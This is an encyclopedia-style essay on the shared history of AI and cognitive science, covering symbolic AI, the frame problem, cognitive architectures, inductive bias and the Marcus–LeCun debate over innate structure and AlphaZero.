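# Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence: Innate Structure, Symbols and the Search for Shared Principles of Intelligence

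## How artificial intelligence and cognitive science began together and separated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem or recognizing a face. Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, remember, reason and use language. Both date from the mid-1950s, when a small group of researchers took up the idea that thinking is a form of computation. If they were right, a computer program could both solve a problem and serve as a theory of how a person solves it. For some years, many of these researchers wanted their programs to do both. The two fields now have different goals and standards of success, and researchers disagree about whether AI lost anything when the fields separated.

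### The common origin

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy asked for ten men to work for two months on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The group met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. The philosopher James Moor says in Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* that the participants were interested in building machines and also wanted a framework for understanding human intelligence.

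The psychologist George Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, dated the conception of cognitive science to 11 September of the same year, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon opened the morning with their "logic machine", a program for proving theorems. Nathaniel Rochester's group from IBM then described using the largest computer available, with a memory of 2,048 words, to test a theory about how nerve cells form working groups. The linguist Noam Chomsky presented a new theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. He left convinced, on grounds "more intuitive than rational", that psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of a larger whole.

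The computer also gave psychologists a scientifically respectable way to discuss mental processes. For decades, American experimenters had followed behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study only observable behaviour because nobody can observe a mental event. A running program, however, had inner steps that anyone could inspect. Gentner (2010) points out in *Psychology in Cognitive Science* that programs that solved problems by explicit steps provided an argument against the charge that all talk of inner processes is unscientific.

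The founders agreed that thinking is computation but not on what kind. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) traces two approaches back to the start. Newell and Simon tried to reverse-engineer reasoning and problem-solving, while Warren McCulloch and Frank Rosenblatt studied what networks of connected nerve cells can compute. Newell and Simon's work belongs to symbolic AI, in which programmers write the symbols and the rules for handling them. The philosopher John Haugeland later named it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. The other approach led to neural networks and to connectionism, the view that such networks are the best models of minds. Psychologists mostly modeled the mind on the digital computer. But analog computers, which solve problems by varying a physical quantity such as a voltage, were decades older, and according to *Questioning Foundations*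 some researchers thought neurons worked more like those.

### How the aims parted

Herbert Simon's mid-1980s lecture *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential* listed two goals for AI research. One was to supplement human brain power with machine power. The other, which he said AI shared with "the related field called cognitive science", was to understand human thinking by building models of it. Simon called the goals complementary, but his chess example shows that a program can achieve the first without achieving the second. The best chess programs of the time examined a million or more possible continuations before each move. Human masters seldom examined more than about a hundred, and played as well or better because they recognized some 50,000 familiar patterns on the board.

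McCarthy was content for AI to separate from the study of human thinking. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that most AI work studies the problems the world presents to intelligence rather than people or animals, and that researchers are free to use methods nobody has observed in people. But he regretted what had happened to chess, which a Russian colleague had called the fruit fly of AI. He thought competition and commerce had turned the field's attention to winning, and he compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

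Cognitive scientists have often been satisfied with models that predict human behavior but cannot perform the task themselves. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, give the example of Fitts's law, a formula that uses a target's size and distance to predict accurately how long a person takes to move a pointer to it. They say AI researchers would demand a system that can move the pointer.

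The fields' different aims shaped their institutions. When the Sloan Foundation, an American charity, was considering an investment in AI in 1977, Miller argued ("shamelessly", he says) that the money would be spent on computers and that AI was only part of a larger movement. He placed psychology, linguistics and computer science at the centre of this movement, with neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy around them. The foundation's committee met once, in Kansas City, where the experts were unwilling to judge each other's fields.

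AI researchers were still prominent in cognitive science in the late 1970s. Gentner counts two of them among the four founders of the journal *Cognitive Science* (1977) and the Cognitive Science Society (1979), and the other two were psychologists who worked in AI. But in a sample of the journal's issues, psychologists rose from about a quarter of the authors in 1978 to over half in 2008. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) concluded from publication data and university curricula that the planned unified field had never formed and that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science. *A Response to Núñez et al.'s "What Happened to Cognitive Science?"* (2019) rejected their criteria and described a thriving field. Rosenbloom and Forbus think the field kept its own identity but now studies almost nothing but human intelligence. In *Bridging Minds and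 Machines*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that progress in AI has mostly meant better performance on practical tasks.

### Three questions that people run together

Proposals to bring the fields back together usually mix three questions:

1. Should AI researchers look for general principles of intelligence, which hold for people, animals and machines alike?
2. How much structure should a learner have before it starts to learn?
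3. Should that structure include symbols, and rules for manipulating them?

Whether intelligence needs innate structure, whether it needs symbols, and whether minds and machines share principles are separate questions. The designers of a convolutional network, a neural network for images, build in the assumption that a detector useful in one part of a picture will be useful in every other part. This gives the network considerable starting structure, none of it symbolic. A programmer could also give a machine a general engine for applying rules but no knowledge to apply them to. McCarthy wanted a general science of the problems that intelligence has to solve, and thought researchers could pursue it largely without studying human beings.

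### Rules and weights

The argument about symbols can be illustrated by the task of turning "X chased Y" into "Y was chased by X", where X and Y are variables that any noun phrase can fill. A symbolic program stores the rule in roughly that form. When it receives "the dog chased the cat", it matches the sentence to the first pattern, sets X to "the dog" and Y to "the cat", and copies each into its place in the second pattern. The program does not use the meaning of "dog", so it works equally well on "the blicket chased the senator", even though it has no information about blickets. For the same reason, it can also transform "the cat chased the dog". However, it turns "she chased him" into "him was chased by she" until a programmer adds a rule for pronouns, and other exceptions need their own rules.

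A neural network contains no such line. It consists of simple units joined by links of different strengths, called weights, and each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity that reaches it. The designers convert the words into lists of numbers, which pass through the links to produce a guess at the passive sentence. A training procedure then compares the guess with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples the guesses are good, and pronouns need no special treatment if the examples contained them.

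It is harder to predict how a trained network will handle a made-up noun such as "blicket". Its weights may move whatever comes before "chased" to the end of the sentence, or they may form a patchwork that works for the nouns in the training examples. Either would give correct answers on familiar nouns, so a tester has to try new ones. Gentner credits the connectionists of the 1980s with showing that behaviour can look as if it follows rules without any codified rules behind it.

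### Where symbols can sit

Symbol manipulation can be built into a machine's original design, as in the program with the chasing rule, or it can arise inside a network through training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on "induction heads", components that form in language models during training and copy items from the input largely regardless of what the items are, much as a variable can stand for any value. In one model, researchers found such components working with others to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …" with "Mary". That circuit failed after small changes to the sentence's syntax, so if it is a rule over variables, the rule is fragile.

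The symbols can instead stay outside the network, in a calculator, program interpreter or proof checker that the network uses as a tool or that its trainers use to mark its answers. A neurosymbolic system joins a network to an explicit symbolic component. Success with such a tool is weak evidence about what the network itself needs from the start, just as people's ability to do long division with pencil and paper doesn't show that long division is innate.

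The boundary between neural networks and symbolic systems is not always clear. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, information at one position in a text can direct attention to another. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to looking up an address in memory, a basic operation of symbolic computing. Whether this makes transformers partly symbolic by design depends on how strictly one defines a symbol system.

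### Marr's levels

Some of this disagreement goes away once the parties say what they are describing. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. The implementation level describes the physical material, such as neurons or silicon, that carries out the steps. Griffiths and colleagues repeat Marr's comparison with bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why a wing gives lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a particular bird takes off.

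In the chasing example, the rule that turns "X chased Y" into "Y was chased by X" correctly describes what both the program and a well-trained network compute, but only the program uses that rule as its algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues apply the same idea to people. Logic and grammar may correctly describe the problems that human minds solve, while something closer to a neural network solves them. If so, a person's reasoning in accordance with logic would be poor evidence that their mind uses rules of logic.

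Using the levels to reconcile opposing views has a problem, because a description can fit a system on familiar inputs and fail on others. The essay *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* reports that simplified models of a network can behave just like the original on the kind of data it was trained on but differ systematically on other data. A critic who thinks a network has only imitated a rule will look for evidence in those differences.

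### Why every learner has a bias

How a learner generalizes depends on more than the examples it has seen. Griffiths and colleagues describe a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess which other strings are. A learner who thinks of the number line expects "3,4 -> 5". One who assumes that valid strings probably share characters with the example expects "3,4 -> 3", and one who reads the arrow as addition expects "3,4 -> 7". All three guesses fit the example. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data.

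Every learner needs a bias, meaning a preference for some rules over others. If mushrooms are either large or small and either red or brown, there are four kinds, and if each kind is either poisonous or safe, there are sixteen possible worlds. A learner that is told the truth about three kinds is left with two possible worlds, one in which the fourth kind is poisonous and one in which it is safe. Any guess is right in one and wrong in the other, so every method of guessing scores 50 per cent on average over all the possible worlds. The same is true with more features and more mushrooms. This is the best-known of the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. A method can do better than chance only if its preferences suit the world it is in. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a formula in which performance depends on the overlap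 between two lists of numbers, each with one weight for every possible rule. Roughly, one list holds the learner's expectations and the other the facts.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, dispute the view, for which the theorem is often cited, that each subject needs a specially designed learner. The average in the theorem gives every possible world equal weight, and almost all of those worlds are patternless. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces the data. At most one in 512 random strings of zeros and ones has a program ten or more digits shorter than the string itself, whereas real data compress well.

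Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks, like real-world data, tend toward simple patterns. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and fed them to convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. They conclude that a single flexible learner biased toward simplicity can work across many subjects.

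The result removes the theorem as an argument for special-purpose design, but it doesn't settle how quickly a general-purpose learner learns. How simple a pattern looks depends on the language used to describe it. For example, "3,4 -> 5" is a simple continuation for a learner that already has the number line. With little data, the language a learner has for describing patterns can matter a great deal.

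Nativists and empiricists both accept that learning needs a bias, but they disagree about what kind. Nativists hold that learning starts from rich structure specific to particular subjects, such as physical objects, number or language, while empiricists hold that it starts from a few general mechanisms. For a machine, "innate" means what the designers put in before training, which one can in principle list. (A network already trained on trillions of words also brings strong biases to its next task, but it learned those.) Innate structure is harder to isolate in infants because they learn from the start, though they do seem to have early biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes, as Griffiths and colleagues note. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites findings that babies can tell monkey faces apart at six months but lose the ability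 by nine months, as they specialize in human faces. An experiment on a nine-month-old therefore measures innate structure and nine months of learning together, and nativists and empiricists disagree about how much of the result to credit to each.

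## Symbolic AI as a theory of mind

Newell and Simon believed that people and computers can both be intelligent because they manipulate symbols. They wrote programs to show that symbol manipulation is enough to solve hard problems, and ran experiments to show that people solve those problems in a similar way.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon turned this belief into a hypothesis about a class of machines called physical symbol systems. Such a system contains physical patterns (symbols) that it can join into larger structures (expressions), and it has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can carry those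 processes out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that any large enough symbol system could be organized to be generally intelligent. Necessity means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. One generally intelligent machine that worked without symbols would refute necessity but not sufficiency. Sufficiency is harder to refute, because a defender can always blame a program's failure on how its programmers organized it.

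Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. They thought AI research tested whether symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, since researchers picked a task that calls for intelligence and tried to write a program for it, while psychology tested whether they are necessary by studying human beings. They also counted the lack of rivals as evidence, because no behaviourist had shown that the mechanisms they proposed could solve a complex problem. That was a fair point in 1976, but neural networks have since become a very specific rival.

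Every digital computer manipulates zeros and ones, and a digital computer can run a neural network. If zeros and ones count as symbols, the claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient for intelligence is close to trivial, as the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994. The hypothesis is interesting only if the symbols stand for the things the system is thinking about, such as a dog or a chess piece.

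Haugeland used this narrower sense when he named GOFAI in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. On his definition, GOFAI theorists hold that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, and that thinking reasonably is automatic symbol manipulation inside us. He coined the term to ask whether GOFAI can produce human-level intelligence in a machine, and whether it is the main method by which brains produce intelligence. The first is roughly the sufficiency question, and the second is narrower than the necessity question because it concerns only brains.

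### Two early programs

In the mid-1950s, Newell and Simon worked with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation to write the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. A computer could in principle find a proof by generating every legal sequence of steps, but *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) estimated that this could take hundreds or thousands of years for theorems the program proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist instead used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but do not guarantee success.

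One of these was to work backwards from the theorem. Given "p implies p" to prove, the program first looked for a stored theorem that it could turn into this one by substitution, and found none. Its second method led to the subproblem of proving "p", which cannot be proved because "p" is not always true. It then found the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)". That left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which was an axiom.

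The program attempted the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. Its success depended on the order of the problems, as a student's does. It proved one theorem in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. With one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. But its designers had built it to prove theorems, without fitting it to human data, and they had no human results on the same problems. In 1971, Simon and Newell conceded in *Human Problem Solving* that the claim to have explained the human process had "rested on slender evidence".

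They took more from people for their next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957. Many of its mechanisms came from transcripts of people who talked aloud while they worked on problems. It kept the method of solution separate from the subject matter, so that one method could serve for logic, puzzles and other tasks. The method, means-ends analysis, works like this:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
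2. Find an action that would reduce that difference.
3. If something blocks the action, make removing the obstacle a new goal and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise take the action and start again.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. Three disks, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on peg C, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. Peg B is a spare.

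The most important difference is that the large disk is on A instead of C. Two disks are on top of it, and C has to be empty when it arrives, so both must go to B. The small disk is on top of the medium disk, so it has to move first. It can't go to B, because the medium disk could not then go there, so the first move is to put the small disk on C.

| Move | Disk | From and to | What the move achieves |
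|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A to C | Uncovers the medium disk and leaves B free |
| 2 | Medium | A to B | Uncovers the large disk |
| 3 | Small | C to B | Empties C |
| 4 | Large | A to C | Removes the first difference |
| 5 | Small | B to A | Uncovers the medium disk and leaves C free |
| 6 | Medium | B to C | Removes the second difference |
| 7 | Small | A to C | Removes the last difference |

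No shorter solution exists. The third move takes the small disk off its final peg, so a solver that accepted only moves towards the goal would get stuck there. Means-ends analysis allows the move because it serves the subgoal of getting the large disk across. However, the programmers supplied the list of possible actions and ranked the differences, so that a misplaced large disk mattered more than a misplaced small one.

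### What people say while they solve problems

The best evidence that people think this way came from asking them to think aloud. Simon and Newell used puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, so trying them one by one would take a person weeks. Many people finish within ten minutes, and they work out the letters in roughly the same order. They begin with the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 gives T = 0 with 1 to carry, and then turn to whichever column leaves the fewest possibilities.

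What people say while solving the Tower of Hanoi can closely follow means-ends analysis. Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) quotes a person who began "The 4 has to go to the 3", meaning that disk 4 belonged on peg 3. The person then noticed that disk 3 was in the way, decided where to put it, and found disk 1 in the way there. Anderson and a colleague also found that people take longer over a move when they must set more subgoals before it. The timing matters because the moves alone show little about the method. Goldwater's *Cognitive Modeling* reports that Simon identified four classes of strategy for the puzzle in 1975, including some in which the look of the pegs triggers the next move.

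Simon and Newell saw a more general limit to this kind of evidence. A capable solver adapts to the task, so its behaviour mostly reflects the task's structure. Anyone who solved DONALD + GERALD efficiently, by whatever inner means, would find the letters in about that order. They concluded that the underlying system "might be almost anything", provided it worked on one thing at a time and had a small short-term memory. They learned more from inefficient behaviour. Chess players explore one line of moves, return to the starting position and explore another, although a computer does better by keeping many positions in memory and going back to the most promising. Simon and Newell attributed this habit to people's small short-term memory. The habit is good evidence about memory, but it doesn't show that the contents are symbols.

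The think-aloud method went out of fashion because researchers had to code every transcript by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, revived it by using a language model to do the coding. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers arithmetically to make 24. Talking slowed people down by about seven seconds a problem but did not noticeably change which problems they found hard, which helps to answer an old worry that talking alters people's thinking.

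Their findings on subgoals are less favourable to Newell and Simon. Only 9 per cent of the attempts contained one, and 58 per cent of the players never set any. The game may explain this, since Anderson had noted that people set subgoals mainly in puzzles where one action must clear the way for another, which is rare in the Game of 24. Players may also have had subgoals that they did not mention. The study cannot test whether people search at all, because the coding scheme represents every transcript as a search. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) applies the same method to machines, comparing 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 15 language models on the same problems.

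### Cognitive architectures

By 1990 Newell thought that psychology had too many small theories, and he called for unified ones. A cognitive architecture is a unified theory written as software. It specifies the memories and basic operations that a mind uses for every task, and researchers add the knowledge for each particular task. Much of this knowledge consists of production rules, which pair a condition with an action, such as "if the column has two known digits, work out the third". Simon and Newell liked these rules because a learner could acquire them one at a time, whereas removing one part of an ordinary program usually breaks the whole program.

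Of the two best-known architectures, ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar mainly for building general AI agents, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). Soar adopted Newell and Simon's scheme of goals, situations and actions. When its rules do not determine what to do next, it sets a subgoal, then stores the result as a new rule to avoid repeating the work.

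Anderson thought that Newell and Simon's theory could not explain why the same person's route, errors and time vary on the same problem. His own theory, ACT-R, is also symbolic but adds numerical strengths, which rise with practice and affect which knowledge the system uses. Both systems are still in use, for example in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026).

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition, based on the features shared by ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma. It has a working memory, a long-term memory for facts, a memory for procedures that determines the next step, and modules for perception and movement. Researchers tested the model on brain scans of 200 people. According to *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, it fitted the communication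 between brain regions better than rival models did.

This supports the arrangement of the parts but leaves open whether they work on symbols. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) describes a way to build the same parts from neural networks. The agreement among the three architectures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their designers drew on the same tradition. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether such convergence meets a proper standard of evidence.

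### Why the programme stalled

Simon and Newell knew in 1971 that their theory explained how people search once they have a way of representing a task (a "problem space"), but not how they arrive at one. They gave the example of a tennis club that holds a knockout tournament for 109 players and wants to know the fewest matches it needs. Searching through the possible pairings is impractical. But each match eliminates one player, and 108 players have to be eliminated, so the answer is always 108. The hard part is finding this way of representing the problem, and in the early programs the programmers did that themselves.

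Programmers could write the logical rules for a puzzle in an afternoon. The everyday world was much harder, and one reason is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot has the rule that after it moves a disk to a peg, the disk is on that peg. If it moves a small disk to peg C, it can deduce that the disk is now there. It cannot deduce that the large disk is still on peg A, or that the table is still brown, because the rule mentions neither. The programmer can add a rule that moving a disk leaves the other disks where they are, and another that it leaves colours unchanged. But with 100 actions and 1,000 facts that might change, it could take nearly 100,000 rules to state what each action leaves unchanged.

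A better solution would be one rule that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule properly, because a new premise there never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians therefore devised systems in which it can. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the leading versions fail on a simple example in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a man. Assuming as few changes as possible allows the expected outcome, in which the man dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the man survives.

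Logicians later repaired this fault. Designers of planning programs had avoided the problem since the early 1970s by listing the facts that each action adds and deletes, and leaving all others as they were. But such a list covers only the effects the programmer foresaw. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out every consequence of what it does. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting another proof, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, told to ignore whatever is irrelevant, stands outside listing things to ignore.

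One response was to write down as much knowledge as possible. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, held hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers obtained by interviewing specialists. Some worked very well within their subject. But they were expensive to maintain, and they gave absurd answers outside their subject. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat described a skin disease program that diagnosed measles when given the details of a rusty car.

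Lenat thought the missing ingredient was common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down by hand. He estimated in 1986 that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Cyc eventually held tens of millions of rules and facts and had commercial uses, but it never became able to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble from the mid-1960s, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He attacked what he called the psychological assumption, that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. He argued that to use a rule, a person must recognize the situations it applies to. If that takes further rules, those need rules for their own use, and the series has to stop somewhere. In people, he thought, it stops at skills and a practical sense of what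 matters, which come from having a body and growing up in a society. A beginner at chess or driving follows rules, while an expert sees what to do. On this view, Cyc could never be finished, because common sense does not consist of facts that someone could list.

Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. But language models have acquired a great deal of common sense from text, without bodies or hand-written rules. This fits his case against rules but counts against any conclusion that computers cannot have common sense.

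### Replies and survivals

Anderson reports Newell's answer on expertise, which was that routine skill and effortful problem-solving have the same organization and differ only in how much search they need. With experience, people learn which action suits which situation and no longer have to search for it. Newell and Simon had already treated each of the thousands of patterns a chess master knows as a symbol with advice attached, much like the condition of a production rule. If so, an expert could follow thousands of rules and experience only intuition. Dreyfus's observations about experts are therefore compatible with rules, but this gives no reason to prefer rules to the weights of a neural network.

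Other defenders say that critics judged symbolic AI by its weakest versions, or that it needs to be combined with other approaches. In *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research*, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird argue for building general AI on a model of human cognition. They argue that even AIs that write fluent text are specialized systems for narrow tasks. That premise is out of date, since a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions. Their case now has to rest on other advantages, such as being able to see how the system reached a decision.

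Symbolic AI has done better as engineering than as a theory of mind. Planning programs schedule robots and factories, and a symbolic planner helped run NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. Chip designers find errors before manufacture using logic solvers, programs that look for values that make a long formula true. Newell, Shaw and Simon's work on lists in 1956 let a running program build new structures in memory, and McCarthy developed the idea into the programming language LISP. Most modern programming languages have inherited this ability. Neurosymbolic systems also use these kinds of tools.

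### Using symbols and being born with them

The claim that adults think by manipulating symbols is easy to confuse with the claim that people are born able to do so. An adult might manipulate symbols only because of years of talking, reading and doing arithmetic. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that thought must have a symbolic structure, but their argument is primarily about that structure, not its origin.

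Newell and Simon's programs embodied the first claim. The Logic Theorist could manipulate symbols from the start because its programmers built the ability in, but this is not evidence of how a person acquires it. The 1958 paper called the program "primarily a performance machine". The program could store the theorems it had proved and remember which subproblems had failed, but it could not acquire a new method.

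Later work in the same tradition did study learning. People who repeatedly attempt the Tower of Hanoi often start with guided trial and error and end up setting goals for whole stacks of disks. Simon helped write a program that improved in a similar way. But the models of this change assumed that the learner already had means-ends analysis.

Members of the tradition also disagreed about where means-ends analysis comes from. Simon and Newell wrote in 1971 that people "certainly bring these programs to the task from previous experience". Anderson wrote in 1993 that he believed the method was innate in humans and other primates. He mentioned evidence that children can use it and that they fail mainly because they represent the problem badly. He also thought the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's work implied that chimpanzees can use it. These observations make an early origin more likely, but the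 children and chimpanzees had already had years to learn the method. Transcripts of adults moving disks cannot settle the question, because people would say the same things whether they had learned the method or been born with it.

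## The case for building in innate structure

Anyone who designs a learning system has to decide what to build into it before training starts. Nativists in AI think designers build in too little. They argue that animals begin life with a great deal of specific structure, and that the most successful learning programs also start with more of it than their makers admit.

### Marcus's formula

The psychologist Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of networks that learn nearly everything from data. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, described cognition as a function of four variables:

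cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats (the forms in which a system can hold information, such as a grid or a tree), *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. The formula works as a checklist of what a learner had before it started. Nobody can calculate with it, since Marcus gives no units and does not say what *f* is.

A true blank slate would have no *r*, no *k* and a tiny *a*, perhaps one rule for adjusting connections after a reward. Marcus attributes roughly this view to the philosopher John Locke, who compared the newborn mind to white paper. No working system can be quite that blank, because the No Free Lunch theorem rules out a learner without preferences.

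The formula can be applied to two programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. The other, AlphaZero, learned the board games chess, shogi and Go.

| | Blank slate | Atari network | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (*a*) | One minimal learning rule | Learning from rewards | Learning from wins and losses, plus a search through possible moves |
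| Formats (*r*) | None | Screen pixels and joystick moves, in a convolutional network | A grid matching the board, in a convolutional network, and a search tree |
| Knowledge (*k*) | None | Nothing about any particular game | The full rules of one game |
| Experience (*e*) | Supplies everything else | About 924 hours of play per game | 44 million games against itself, for chess |

By this count, the Atari network is much closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero. The categories are loose, though. Convolution could go in any of the first three rows because it is a procedure, a way of arranging information, and an assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

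The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) objects in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that nobody holds the blank-slate view in the first column. He points out that even the strictest behaviourists assumed biological needs, reflexes and biases of attention, without which an animal could not begin to form associations. He proposes a fairer comparison, between systems that have abstract knowledge programmed in by hand and systems that have only general abilities for learning such knowledge. If Buckner is right, Marcus has to show that a successful program needed the kind of structure that empiricists leave out, not just that it had some built-in structure.

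### The debate with LeCun

Marcus had named the structure he wanted on 5 October 2017, in a debate at New York University with Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks and was then working at Facebook. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, announced the two positions in advance. LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most, and Marcus that such systems would stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular subjects. Marcus's list had ten elements, which he took from his own book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and from Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge in infants:

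1. Representations of objects
2. Structured, algebraic representations, which build complex expressions out of parts
3. Operations over variables, like the rule for "X chased Y"
4. A distinction between types and tokens, such as dogs in general and the dog next door
5. A capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that endure over time
6. A way to represent an object's affordances, meaning the actions it makes possible
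7. Spatiotemporal contiguity, or connectedness in space and time
8. Causality
9. Translational invariance, which lets a system recognize a thing wherever it appears
10. A capacity to weigh costs against benefits

The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on which items on Marcus's list had to be innate in an AI system. LeCun answered that none did and proposed no others. Marcus later decided that his own list was too short, since it left out time and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions.

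The list combines two separate proposals. Items 2 to 4 amount to innate symbol manipulation, while most of the others are concepts for dealing with the everyday world. A designer could build in a concept of objects without any rules over variables, or the reverse.

LeCun's answer is hard to reconcile with item 9, because his own convolutional networks build in translational invariance. Marcus quotes a 1989 paper in which LeCun concluded that networks generalize better when more knowledge is built into them. Marcus has also said that LeCun's later model of an intelligent agent includes an innate architecture and an innate motivational system. But an architecture and a set of drives contain no knowledge of objects or causes, so LeCun could accept both and still reject most of the list without contradiction.

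### How blank AlphaZero was

Two weeks after the debate, DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in *Nature*. The paper described AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself Go, as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. In December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the claim to AlphaZero. Starting from random play and given only the rules, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

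AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program used Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 800 lines of play before each move. The search favoured moves that the network rated highly and that it had not yet tried often, and it averaged the network's estimates of the positions it reached. The moves the search favoured then became the training target for the network's move probabilities, and the result of the game became the target for its estimate of the winner. As the network improved, the search improved too and gave the network better targets. AlphaZero did not lose any of the 100 games it played in a match against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

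Marcus replied that much was in place before the first game:

- **Tree search.** DeepMind's programmers wrote it, and nothing in training could have produced or removed it.
- **Convolution.** The network's layout assumes that a local pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, which is roughly true of Go.
- **The rules.** The search used them to work out the position after each imagined move and to tell when a game was over and who had won.
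- **Board symmetries.** A Go position keeps its meaning if someone rotates the board or views it in a mirror, so AlphaGo Zero's designers turned each training position into eight.

He added that the designers knew Go well. One of them, Fan Hui, was a former European champion.

These facts are largely undisputed. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge they had given AlphaZero, including the rules, the board-shaped grid, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum length for games. They were right that AlphaZero had no human games to copy and no human advice about good play. But it started with a search procedure and a rule book, so Marcus was also right that it was not a blank slate.

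It is less clear which parts of this structure the program needed. AlphaZero did not use the board symmetries, which chess lacks, yet at Go it won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that did. The two programs also trained differently, so the match does not isolate the effect of the symmetries. Convolution suits chess less well than Go, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns move only forwards, but the same design mastered both games. When the team replaced its board-shaped coding of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical.

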